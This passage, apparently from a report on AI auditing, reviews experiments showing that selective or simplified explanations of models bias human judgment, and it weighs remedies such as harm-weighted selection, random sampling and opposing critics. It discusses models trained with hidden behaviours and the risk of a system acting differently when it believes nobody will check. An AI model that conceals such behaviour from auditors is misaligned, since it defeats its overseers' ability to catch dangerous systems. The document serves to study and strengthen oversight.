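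Audit findings depend on the same kinds of qualification as scientific papers, although papers are not reasoning traces. "We found no response to signs of missing oversight in the 40 requests we examined" could easily become "The system does not respond to signs of missing oversight." This small change could pass for good editing, but it removes the statement of coverage that Barez and colleagues want reports to include. Someone who reads only the second version has no reason to ask about the requests that nobody examined.

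### Reading only the correct answers

Researchers who study whether written reasoning is faithful sometimes examine only the tasks that the model answered correctly. This can help exclude confused responses, but it can also make the reasoning look more faithful than it is. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured the effect with arithmetic problems in which each step depends on earlier ones. They gave a model the original problem, then a version with one intermediate value changed, and measured faithfulness by whether the model's answer changed to the new correct one.

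Their largest experiment gave 1,000 problems to GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| Original answer | Problems | Right response to the edit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 515 | 299 | 58.1% |
| Wrong | 485 | 208 | 42.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 507 | 50.7% |

An evaluator who looked only at correct answers would report 58.1 percent instead of 50.7, an overestimate of 7.4 percentage points. In general, if *C* is 1 for a correct original answer and *A* is 1 for the right response to the edit, the gap is Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1). The covariance is positive when correct answers and right responses tend to occur together. Here it is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515, or about 0.038, and dividing by 0.515 gives the gap of 0.074. There is no gap if the two are unrelated, or if the model answers everything correctly.

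Pan and Pan use a causal diagram to explain how such a gap could arise. It has seven variables, but two parts of it matter most:

- Correct original answer ← difficulty → right response to the edit
- Reliance on the written steps → correct original answer ← shortcut

In the first part, hard problems lead to more wrong answers and more wrong responses to the edit, so keeping only the correct answers leaves a sample of easier problems.

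In the second part, a model can reach a correct answer by following its written steps or by using a shortcut, such as a remembered answer. Suppose it relies on the steps in half of all problems, has a shortcut in half, and the two are unrelated. If either is enough for a correct answer, it gets 75 percent of the problems right. It relied on its steps in two-thirds of those, compared with half of all problems, because the evaluator has discarded every problem where it had neither. The selection also makes the two look connected, because the model relied on its steps for every correct answer without a shortcut but for only half of those where one was available. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, such as correctness here, a collider, and selecting cases by its value can create this kind of misleading association.

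The experiments gave some support to the first explanation but did not test the second. The number of steps in a problem, a rough measure of difficulty, accounted for 42.8 percent of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is unexplained. Pan and Pan detected no shortcuts in their main experiments. All four models that made mistakes had positive gaps, from 1.6 to 7.4 points, but only two of the gaps were statistically significant. Counting missing answers as failures made the gaps somewhat larger.

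The error can be bigger than the published gap for an auditor who wants to know why a system fails. GLM-5.3's written reasoning passed the test for 42.9 percent of its wrong answers, about 15 points lower than for its correct ones. Examples in which a system did well are a poor guide to how far its reasoning can be trusted when it fails, even if developers have good reasons to present them.

Pan and Pan recommend scoring every response whenever researchers can work out the right reaction to an edit, which is easy in arithmetic but usually impossible for tasks such as reviewing a contract. When researchers cannot work it out, Pan and Pan suggest that evaluators state which responses they included. An auditor who receives only the correct responses cannot calculate the gap, because the formula also requires the responses the developer left out.

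## Do simplified explanations make people trust AI too much?

Many experiments have tested how explanations affect people who use AI systems. They usually measure stated trust, overreliance or decision accuracy, which are easy to confuse. Stated trust is the trust people report in a questionnaire. Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Decision accuracy is how often people's final answers are right, whether or not they followed the system.

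An explanation can improve people's accuracy while making them overrely on AI more. Suppose an AI system advises people on 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 of them right. Without explanations, people accept 80 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, so they get 64 + 12 = 76 questions right. With explanations, they accept 90 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones, so they get 72 + 8 = 80 questions right, even though overreliance has gone up by half. If the system got only 50 questions right, the same change in behaviour would lower people's accuracy from 70 to 65 percent.

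Auditors could face the same problem. If most systems are safe, a display that makes auditors more willing to approve any system may improve their overall accuracy, even though they approve more of the dangerous ones.

### Incomplete explanations and distorted ones

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied how much an explanation left out and how accurately it described the rest. They built a music recommender and tested it on 17 people with no background in computer science. The system found artists by looking at listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs using 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo. Participants heard up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the system had picked each song.

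The least complete explanation showed five of the 15 similar listeners. The most complete one showed all 15, the system's confidence in each choice and a chart of the whole process. The most accurate explanation showed some of the system's actual decision trees, while the least accurate replaced all 100 with one tree with a single test.

People given complete and accurate explanations got three of the four highest scores for understanding, and only they correctly described how the system chose songs. This surprised Kulesza and colleagues, who had expected so much information to overwhelm people and a medium version to work best. Most people given the medium version scored near the bottom.

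Participants found very inaccurate explanations more demanding and lost trust in them. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that readers can sense oversimplification. However, these explanations were complete but distorted. Readers may be less suspicious of ones that are accurate but incomplete. The study had only about four people in each group, so it can suggest such differences but not measure them reliably. It also examined trust in the explanations, not in the recommender.

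### Leaving out race and gender

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tried to mislead people about a model that advises judges on bail. The model predicts whether a defendant released before trial will flee or commit another crime. The researchers showed 47 law students the 37 kinds of information in a set of court records and asked which ones such a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider whether the defendant had been in jail before or had missed earlier court dates.

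Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring past jail terms and missed court dates. It consisted of if-then rules, so people could read it directly. They also produced three sets of substitute rules, which almost always made the same prediction as the model but could use different information. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the substitute sets, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

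| What the students saw | Race and gender | Past jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Substitute rules | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Substitute rules | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Substitute rules | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

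The students' verdicts and the reasons they gave depended almost entirely on whether race and gender were shown. When they were, also showing past jail terms and missed court dates did not make the verdicts on the model more favorable. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but a gap of 60 points or more is unlikely to be due to chance.

A rule can match a model's predictions without using the same information, because different kinds of information are often correlated. Suppose a model rejects everyone of one race and accepts everyone else, and the people it rejects are exactly those who live in one postcode. A rule that mentions only the postcode would predict every decision correctly, even though the model doesn't use postcodes. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model's predictions perfectly and still mislead people in this way.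 So an auditor can't rule out the problem by checking that an explanation predicts the model's outputs.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of selection, because the substitute rules did more than omit causes. A rule about past jail terms describes something the model did not do, so it is unfaithful by the definition used so far, although the students had been warned that the rules showed correlations, not causes. The experiment also had no group that judged the model without an explanation. The 70 and 88 percent figures might be higher than the students' trust would have been with no explanation, or race and gender might have lowered trust wherever they appeared.

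Even so, this experiment is unusually close to an audit. The students judged a whole model, and the explanations left out information they considered disqualifying. The six students outside the main experiment could explore different explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Race is an obvious thing to ask about, but an auditor might not think to ask whether a system responds to signs that it is not being monitored.

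### Reasons that readers already accept

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai and colleagues (2023) tried to help readers by adapting explanations to them. Online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from a model that was wrong about half of the 20 reviews each person saw. The ordinary explanation highlighted the ten words that seemed to have influenced the model most. The selective version greyed out any of these that readers would probably consider irrelevant, such as "this" or "movie".

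In the first experiment, with 118 people, those in the selective groups began by indicating which words mattered to them in ten reviews. A small program learned their preferences and used them to decide what to grey out. These groups found the AI more helpful, felt more comfortable using it and thought they understood it better than people who saw the ordinary explanations. Their decisions were not significantly better, and people who had listed relevant words from scratch tended to do slightly worse.

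The second experiment, with 161 people, used one set of preferences for everyone, taken from participants in the first. Among people who saw randomly chosen reviews, the selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6 to 81.8 percent and cut overreliance from 44.4 to 31.5 percent. Among those who saw the same 20 reviews as in the first experiment, the selective explanations did not significantly change accuracy or overreliance, but they did make people feel they understood the AI better. Lai and colleagues think those 20 reviews were unrepresentative, because two of them accounted for most of the mistakes in the first experiment.

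The randomly chosen reviews provide good evidence that a selective explanation can reduce overreliance. This is probably because, when the model was wrong, many of the words that misled it were irrelevant. Greying them out raised the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer from 35.9 to 43.5 percent.

But an auditor needs to judge the model rather than the film. A model that treats the word "this" as evidence that a review is negative has a fault, and the selective display made that fault less noticeable, yet people felt they understood the model better. Lai and colleagues greyed out such words instead of removing them because removal would hide how the model works, and they suggest leaving the original explanation intact where faithfulness is critical.

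### Do readers know what an explanation doesn't cover?

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people can tell what an explanation leaves open. They showed 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four kinds of explanation for simple models that predict the risk of a disease. All the explanations were accurate. For each one, participants marked two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them.

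For instance, one patient was told that the model would have predicted a low risk if her glucose had been 150 and her body mass index 30. This doesn't show that glucose and body mass index were the most important factors in her result. Changes to other factors, which the explanation doesn't mention, might also have led to a low-risk prediction.

| Kind of explanation | Correct about the statement it settled |
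|---|---|
| A graph of how two factors affect the prediction | 85% |
| A chart of how important each factor is overall | 68% |
| A change that would have altered the prediction | 53% |
| The model itself, as a formula or decision tree | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that the explanations left open. They did best with explanations that described a change, correctly answering "cannot infer" 39 percent of the time, only slightly better than guessing among the three options. They did significantly worse with the other three kinds of explanation. The graph was the easiest to understand, but most people also inferred things from it that it did not show.

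People who wrongly thought that an explanation settled a question were more confident than those who realised it did not. Participants who understood more of the stated content were also not significantly better at recognising what was missing. An auditor who checks that she can follow an explanation could therefore still misjudge its limits.

Some errors may have come from the answer format, since people may be reluctant to choose "cannot infer" over true or false. The experiment also measured understanding rather than trust. But it provides direct evidence that readers fill in gaps in true explanations, which is how a four-path display could mislead an auditor. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues have since proposed pairing explanations so that one compensates for likely misreadings of the other (*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, 2025).

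### Explanations with little or nothing in them

If people trust a system merely because it offers an explanation, the choice of which causes to include may matter less than it seems. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations that conveyed no information affected trust about as much as real ones. In another, people trusted a system more when they saw a stated accuracy, even one of only 50 percent. A coverage figure might also reassure an auditor just because it is a number.

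In their own experiment, Spillner and colleagues asked 80 people to guess whether ten old entries in the Eurovision Song Contest had come first or last. They then saw an AI system's suggestions, which were right only half the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also read a plausible explanation of each suggestion. ChatGPT had written these explanations around randomly chosen lines from the songs, so they had nothing to do with how the suggestions came about.

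When the AI disagreed with them, people in both groups mostly kept their own answers, switching to the AI's only 8 percent of the time on average, with or without explanations. Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. Stated trust was higher with explanations, however, with a median score of −0.22 compared with −0.55 without them, on a scale from −2 to 2.

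These results hint that an empty explanation can affect what people report without affecting what they do. They can't establish this, because only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire and none of the differences was statistically significant. Having to answer first may also have made people stick to their choices. More worrying for an auditor, no participant pointed out that some explanations mentioned things the AI supposedly could not know, such as how the singer performed.

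In *Explanations that backfire*, Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado (2022) asked 573 people to judge an AI system that either decided which patients to treat first or predicted whether offenders would reoffend. People saw no explanation, an opaque one, a simple one or a detailed one. The opaque explanations reduced trust and understanding. The simple ones had stronger effects on trust and understanding than the detailed ones, although they contained less information. The amount of detail did not affect how fair people thought the system was.

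Together with the recommender study, this suggests that readers penalise an explanation when they can tell that something is wrong with it. A short, clear explanation avoids that penalty even if it omits something important. But Ferguson and colleagues measured people's opinions of a system, which don't always predict how they will use it.

### Seeing the whole formula and missing the mistake

Explanations can cause problems even when they omit nothing. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found that people who could see an entire model could be worse at catching its mistakes than people who saw only its predictions. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw its formula. The shortest formula used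 two features, valuing each bathroom at $350,000 and each square foot at $1,000. A longer one used eight.

To test whether people would catch errors, the researchers showed them an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it did not account for how implausible that many bathrooms were. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the model's formula corrected this mistake less than those who did not. The result was the same in the second experiment, where the researchers reduced the prices to match a typical American market.

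In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made a difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd layout of the apartment. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some people a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, people again corrected the model less when they saw the formula. The reported statistics imply Cohen's *d* of about 0.37 for one odd apartment and 0.35 for another, which are between small and medium effects. With the message, the formula made no significant difference.

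The two-feature formula was true, complete and short, and the screen showed the number of bedrooms, so participants had all the information they needed to see the problem. Selection bias therefore can't explain this result, and giving an auditor the missing causes won't always be enough to correct her verdict.

Seeing the two-feature formula did help people predict the model's output. In the first experiment, these people were also slightly more confident in the model than those who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. Understanding a model, expressing confidence in it and catching its errors were largely separate.

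Simpler formulas also helped in some ways. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests. The length of the formula seemed to matter little for catching mistakes.

### When do explanations reduce overreliance?

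*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on three sets of tasks with an AI system about as accurate as the people using it. The system's advice helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

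The example with 100 questions shows this pattern. An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the system can raise or lower their accuracy, depending on how often the system is right. An explanation is useful as a check only if it leads people to accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that whether explanations make people rely on AI too much depends on how much work it takes to check the system. If people can easily solve a problem themselves, an explanation saves them little effort. If the explanation is as hard to follow as the problem, they may accept the AI's answer without checking. Explanations should reduce overreliance when the problem is hard and the explanation makes an error easy to find.

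They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes. The table shows the reduction on the statistical model's scale, where zero means no effect.

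| Maze | Estimated reduction in overreliance | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The highlighted routes may have had a smaller benefit in the medium mazes, but the experiment could not confirm it. In the largest mazes, they also made people's answers more accurate.

In a second experiment, another 170 people received the same kind of information in words, as a list such as "left, up, right, up". They overrelied on the AI more than people who saw the highlighted route, and as much as people who saw no explanation. Since the content was the same, the form of an explanation can determine whether it helps. This may matter for the prose explanations of language models, which can be easy to read but laborious to check.

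In a small follow-up, 15 people saw the highlighted route turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. Another 16 people saw a route that stopped at the wall, and they relied on wrong suggestions less than people with no explanation did. Omitting part of the explanation probably helped in the second version, because the gap showed where the AI had gone wrong.

However, a program must detect the error to cut off or recolour the route at the right place. Anyone who followed the ordinary highlighted route from start to finish would reach the wall. But with a partial explanation of a language model, an auditor can follow all four displayed causes of an approval and find nothing wrong, because the problem is in a path that the display omits.

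### How many of these studies test selection?

To isolate the effect of selection, an experiment should keep the model and its outputs the same, show only true statements, and vary which causes the explanation includes. Most of the studies changed something else or measured a different kind of judgment.

| Study | Main difference between groups or conditions | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
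| Kulesza and colleagues | How much the explanation covered, and how accurately | Understanding; trust in the explanation |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | Which information the rules used | Willingness to deploy the model |
| Lai and colleagues | Which words the display greyed out | Accuracy; overreliance; opinions of the AI |
| Ferguson and colleagues | How much detail the explanation gave | Stated trust; understanding; fairness |
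| Xuan and colleagues | The kind of explanation | Understanding of what it did and did not settle |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Whether people saw the formula, and its length | Ability to predict the model; correction of its errors |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Whether there was an explanation, and its form | Overreliance; accuracy |
| Bansal and colleagues | Whether there was an explanation | Acceptance of advice; accuracy |
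| Spillner and colleagues | Whether there was a bogus explanation | Changes of answer; stated trust |

Four of the nine studies (on music, bail, film reviews and levels of detail) mainly compared explanations that differed in content or amount. None fully isolates selection as it would occur in an audit. The music study was very small, the bail study used rules that the model did not follow, and the film study concerned reviews and kept the greyed-out words visible. Ferguson and colleagues varied the amount of detail, which is different from choosing harmless causes over dangerous ones. The loan-model experiments described earlier changed the display while keeping the model fixed, but they weren't designed to hide a particular cause either.

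People's verdicts can depend heavily on whether they can see an objectionable cause, and they often infer more from true explanations than those explanations support. But simplified explanations do not always increase overreliance, and in the film study a selective display reduced it. How often selection alone leads people to approve an unsafe system is unknown.

A better experiment could show auditors several models, some with a dangerous path. One group would see the four largest causes of each output, another would see four random causes, and a third would see all the causes. Every statement shown would be true, and the researchers would compare how often each group approved the safe and the dangerous models.

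They would also need to separate bias from lack of evidence. In the earlier example, the right estimate of the probability of danger after a clean display was about 16 percent. An auditor who gives that estimate and approves a model that turns out to be dangerous has made a reasonable judgment from poor evidence, while one who says 8 percent has failed to correct for the selection. Asking only whether people trust a model, as Lakkaraju and Bastani did, can't distinguish these cases.

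Such an experiment would require many auditors. If 50 percent of them would approve a dangerous model after a full explanation and 70 percent after a selective one, researchers would need about 93 auditors in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That may be one reason most studies recruit members of the public.

### Can members of the public stand in for auditors?

Most participants in these experiments had little at stake. People in the apartment study earned between $1 and $2.50 for the whole task, whereas an auditor may spend weeks on a system and risk her reputation on the verdict. The difference probably matters, because people relied less on wrong suggestions when Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for each correctly solved maze from 1 cent to 50 cents.

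Auditors should therefore make fewer mistakes from not bothering to check. But extra effort helps only if the evidence is in what they are shown. Someone who studies a maze for longer may notice that the route crosses a wall, but if an explanation lists four harmless causes and omits a fifth, studying it for longer won't reveal the missing one.

Expertise has a similar limit. The law students knew more about the subject than most participants in such studies. Of the original 47, 16 said they knew the bail process in depth, and the rest were at least somewhat familiar with it. They recognised race and gender as unacceptable and rejected the model when the rules mentioned them, but most were willing to deploy it when the rules did not. Their legal knowledge helped them judge the rules they were shown, but it did not help them work out what the model was using. Specialists in machine learning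 might do better, because they would know that rules can match a model's predictions without describing how it works.

Selection can also be more useful when the people doing it know the task. Lai and colleagues attribute their success partly to ordinary people's good sense of which words make a film review positive or negative. They doubt that the method would work as well if the people choosing the relevant words knew little about the task. An auditor may know a lot about software but have no reliable sense of which internal features of a language model are relevant to danger.

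In the studies of mazes, songs and film reviews, people also made a different kind of judgment, deciding whether to accept individual suggestions. An auditor usually has to decide whether a whole system is fit for use, often from a small sample of its outputs. Accepting a wrong exit affects only one maze, but an auditor who approves a dangerous system accepts every later output that depends on the path she missed.

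## Which ways of simplifying reduce the bias?

Simplification is unavoidable, so a remedy has to give the auditor a better chance of seeing a dangerous path, or at least a better idea of how strongly a clean display suggests that there isn't one. In the six-path example, sorting by size revealed the dangerous path in only 25 percent of the models that had one, and a clean display lowered the probability that a model had one from 20 to about 16 percent.

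### Stating the selection rule

The easiest remedy is to keep the display as it is and explain to the auditor how the tool chose the paths. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) tested how exact such an explanation has to be. They gave each of 186 students a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls and showed the student every red one, but showed each blue one with a probability of only 10 percent. The student then guessed how many red balls were in the urn. Under this rule, even when the urn has only 10 red balls, about 53 percent of the balls shown are red on average.

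| What the students knew | Share of guesses that the urn had 60 red balls |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| Only that some draws were hidden | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% |

The right share was about a third, so students who knew the rule showed almost no bias. A vague warning barely helped. All three groups were about equally confident, and their confidence tended to grow from round to round. Students who had taken more statistics courses did no better.

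A label such as "other influences, 10 percent" is a vague warning of this kind. But stating a largest-first rule exactly might not help an auditor much either. The students' rule referred to colour, which they had to estimate, whereas a largest-first rule refers to size and the auditor wants to know about danger. It would be more useful to tell her that the designers had tried the tool on 200 models with a dangerous path and that the display had shown the path in 50 of them. She could then work out the 16 percent herself.

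She would still have to remember to do so. Many of Enke's participants knew the rule exactly and ignored the hidden numbers anyway, so a reminder should probably go beside the display, not in an appendix. Even with a correct estimate, she would not see the missing path.

### Choosing paths by possible harm

A tool could instead multiply each path's contribution by a score for how much harm the path could do. For example, ordinary considerations might score 1, the wording of the request 3, and signs that nobody will check the output 20.

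| Causal path | Contribution | Harm score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change passed its tests | 34% | 1 | 34 |
| The change was small | 26% | 1 | 26 |
| The author had a good record | 18% | 1 | 18 |
| The request came through the usual channel | 12% | 1 | 12 |
| The wording of the request | 7% | 3 | 21 |
| Signs that nobody will check | 3% | 20 | 60 |

The four highest products now include the path the auditor most wanted to see, but the author's record and the usual channel drop out, and coverage falls from 90 to 70 percent. The new display is therefore a worse account of why the system approved this change.

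If 20 of every 100 models have a dangerous path and a harm-weighted rule shows it in 90 percent of them, 2 dangerous models and all 80 safe ones produce a clean display. The probability of danger after a clean display is then 2/82, or about 2 percent. This assumes that the labels are right, that the auditor notices the path, that no harmless path looks dangerous and, most importantly, that whoever sets the scores can recognise danger. If the last path had scored 1 because nobody had thought about unobserved behaviour, it would have ranked last again.

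The table shows what happens when some of these assumptions fail. In the middle rows, half of the dangerous models have a kind of path that the designers know about, and the other half have an unfamiliar kind.

| What the harm-weighted rule shows | Dangerous models with a clean display | Safe models with a clean display | Probability of danger after a clean display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of all dangerous paths | 2 | 80 | 2.4% |
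| 90% of the known kinds, 25% of the unfamiliar | 8.5 | 80 | 9.6% |
| 90% of the known kinds, none of the unfamiliar | 11 | 80 | 12.1% |
| 90% of all dangerous paths, plus something alarming in 30% of safe models | 2 | 56 | 3.4% |

An auditor who believes the first row applies when the third does will think a model is about five times safer than it is. In the last row, her clean displays are still quite reliable, but she also has to investigate 42 alarming displays, 24 of which come from safe models.

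The rule loses most of its value as a check if the developer uses the same list of known dangers before the audit. Suppose the developer finds and repairs the nine models whose known dangers the rule can reveal. This makes the models safer, but 11 dangerous ones remain, ten of them with unfamiliar dangers. Even if the display shows a quarter of those ten, a clean result lowers the probability of danger only from 11 to about 9 percent.

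There is some evidence that selecting by apparent harm helps auditors find some dangers at the expense of others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent try to identify each model's behaviour. Normally the agent only chatted with the model. In one version, it could also read summaries of 50 conversations between the model and another program, which had tried 106 scenarios and kept the conversations that scored highest for being concerning or bizarre.

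With these summaries, the agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17. But its success with a behaviour concerning animal welfare fell from 60 attempts to 37, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues put the limited benefit down to the scenarios, which mostly offered the model opportunities for serious sabotage. (This is not a clean test of selection, because the agent received extra material, not a different choice from the same material.)

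### Looking for what is unfamiliar

One way to look for unknown dangers is to select causes because they are unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, built a library of features from four language models, then used it to reconstruct as much as possible of a fifth model's internal activity. They extracted a separate set of features from whatever the library could not reconstruct. An auditor who uses this method can examine the unreconstructed activity as well as measure what percentage of the total it makes up.

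To test it, they trained models to promote a fictional dessert brand, Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion or the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, across two models, the top-ranked feature in the remainder corresponded to the planted objective. They could also stop the model from pursuing the objective by intervening on the planted mechanism. For comparison, they retrained two standard methods on one of the two models, and neither ranked the planted objective first.

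These objectives were ideal for the method because none of the reference models had them. If all five models had learned to behave differently when nobody was checking, the library might well include that tendency, and it would not stand out in the remainder. The remainder was also large, making up 59 percent of the variance in one new model's activity and 73 percent in the other's. Much of what is unusual about a model will be harmless, so someone still has to decide which entries on the list matter.

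### Adding a random sample

Paths can be sampled at random without anyone knowing what a dangerous one looks like. Suppose the display keeps its four largest paths and adds one of the two omitted paths, chosen by coin toss. A dangerous path that was too small to appear now has a 50 percent chance of appearing. On average, 7.5 of the 15 dangerous models that used to look clean still do, so the probability that a model with a clean display is dangerous falls to 7.5/87.5, or about 9 percent.

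If the path is active every time and the tool tosses a new coin for each explanation of the same model, five clean displays lower the probability of danger to about 0.6 percent, compared with 16 percent under the largest-first rule alone.

Random sampling also makes the common mistake of ignoring hidden information less harmful. When Enke's program chose at random which numbers to show, many participants still ignored the hidden ones, but their errors were no longer consistently in one direction, because the average of a random selection is as likely to be too high as too low.

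Real graphs have far more than two omitted paths. If a tool omits 1,000 and shows five of them at random, a particular path has a 0.5 percent chance of appearing in each explanation. The auditor would need to read about 600 explanations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Random sampling is much better for estimating how common something is than for finding a particular path. If she examines 300 randomly chosen omitted paths and none is dangerous, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all omitted paths are dangerous. In a graph with 10,000 omitted paths, nearly 100 could still be dangerous.

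The US Internal Revenue Service faces a similar choice and uses both methods. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) explains that the agency selects some tax returns because they look likely to be wrong, and others at random to estimate how many taxpayers break the rules. It groups taxpayers by income and the tax credits they claim, then samples from each group. The random audits also help train a program that picks suspicious returns. Someone auditing an AI could likewise sample separately from rarely active features and features nobody has managed to label, and add any new kind of danger they find to the harm scores.

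The comparison fails once the sample has been drawn. A tax inspector can ask for receipts, but an auditor who draws an obscure feature may have no way to find out whether it is dangerous. She could ask the developer's staff. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors choose pieces of a laboratory's research and question the people responsible, who have to explain them without help from AI. But under this proposal, staff would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry as a whole understands.

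### Several summaries, or an opponent

An auditor could also ask for several explanations of the same output. If each has a 25 percent chance of showing a dangerous path when there is one, and those chances are independent, the chance that at least one of four explanations shows it is 68 percent. The probability of danger after four clean explanations would be about 7 percent. But if all four tools rank paths by size, they will tend to omit the same path, and the probability will be about 16 percent, the same as after one clean explanation, with four times as much to read. The benefit depends on whether the tools miss different things, which is easy to overlook when they come from different companies.

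An opponent has a reason to look for what the developer's explanation leaves out. In the six-path example, an opponent who could add one path would pick the one that responds to signs that nobody will check. Two-sided arguments reduced overreliance in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, but people still did no better than with a search engine.

How much an opponent reduces the bias can depend on how the two sides share the space in the report. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) analyse two advocates who choose which true evidence to show a reader who averages whatever she sees. To adapt their numerical example to an audit, suppose that one fifth of the findings about a system have a danger rating of 9 and the rest have a 4, so the true average is 5. The critic and the developer each hold half of the findings. If the critic fills half of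 the report with 9s and the developer fills the other half with 4s, the reader arrives at an average of 6.5.

Suppose an institution gives every finding its own fixed space before anyone knows the results, and leaves the space blank if the owner withholds the finding. The critic publishes only 9s, which fill a fifth of her space, and the developer publishes only 4s, which fill four fifths of his. The reader sees four times as many 4s as 9s, so the average of what the reader sees is 5. Both advocates are as selective as before, but the critic can no longer make rare findings look common.

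(This is a theoretical result for very large collections of evidence. It also assumes that both sides draw on the same kind of evidence.)

Without fixed spaces, each side can leave out all but its most extreme findings when evidence is plentiful. Cao and Sun show that the reader's conclusion then depends on the most extreme values possible and on how the institution divides the space, rather than on the truth.

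For an auditor, though, an average may be the wrong thing to estimate. If a single dangerous path is enough to refuse approval, she wants the critic to focus on the worst one, however rare it is. This can cause false alarms, because a critic who finds nothing serious can still present the harmless path that looks most sinister. Letting the developer reply, preferably with an experiment on the model, would help.

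The critic also needs access to the unpruned material, which a developer may not want to give. Paying a second expert to search the full graph could easily cost more than any of the other remedies.

### Revealing detail in stages

Designers often handle crowded screens with progressive disclosure, showing a simple view first and letting people open the details. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) studied this with a program that rated how positive or negative people's writing was. One version showed only an overall rating, while the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. In the first study, 100 people tried both versions. They expected the more detailed version to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Some seem to have found the colours distracting, and the colours may have undermined their simple ideas of how the program worked.

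A second study suggested that people may benefit from a simplified first view, partly because it hides possible errors. That may be reasonable for someone getting used to a program, but an auditor's job is to find errors. The ratings from the program in this study were off by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and colouring individual words made it easier to see why.

Progressive disclosure keeps the omitted causes available in a second view, but the auditor has little reason to open it if the first view looks harmless. Suppose she opens the full list after 20 percent of clean first views and always spots a dangerous path there. Of the 15 dangerous models that look clean at first, she misses 12, and a model in which she finds nothing still has about a 13 percent chance of being dangerous. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues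 (2026) recommend progressive disclosure for tools that let people inspect a model's internals, but they have not tested it on auditors. A safer version might show the most worrying paths in the first view and put the ordinary ones behind a button.

### Making the auditor think first

Forced reflection makes people think before they accept an explanation, but leaves the explanation unchanged. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people. For each picture of a meal, participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it failed to recognise the key ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

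Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how people chose the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

| Condition | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
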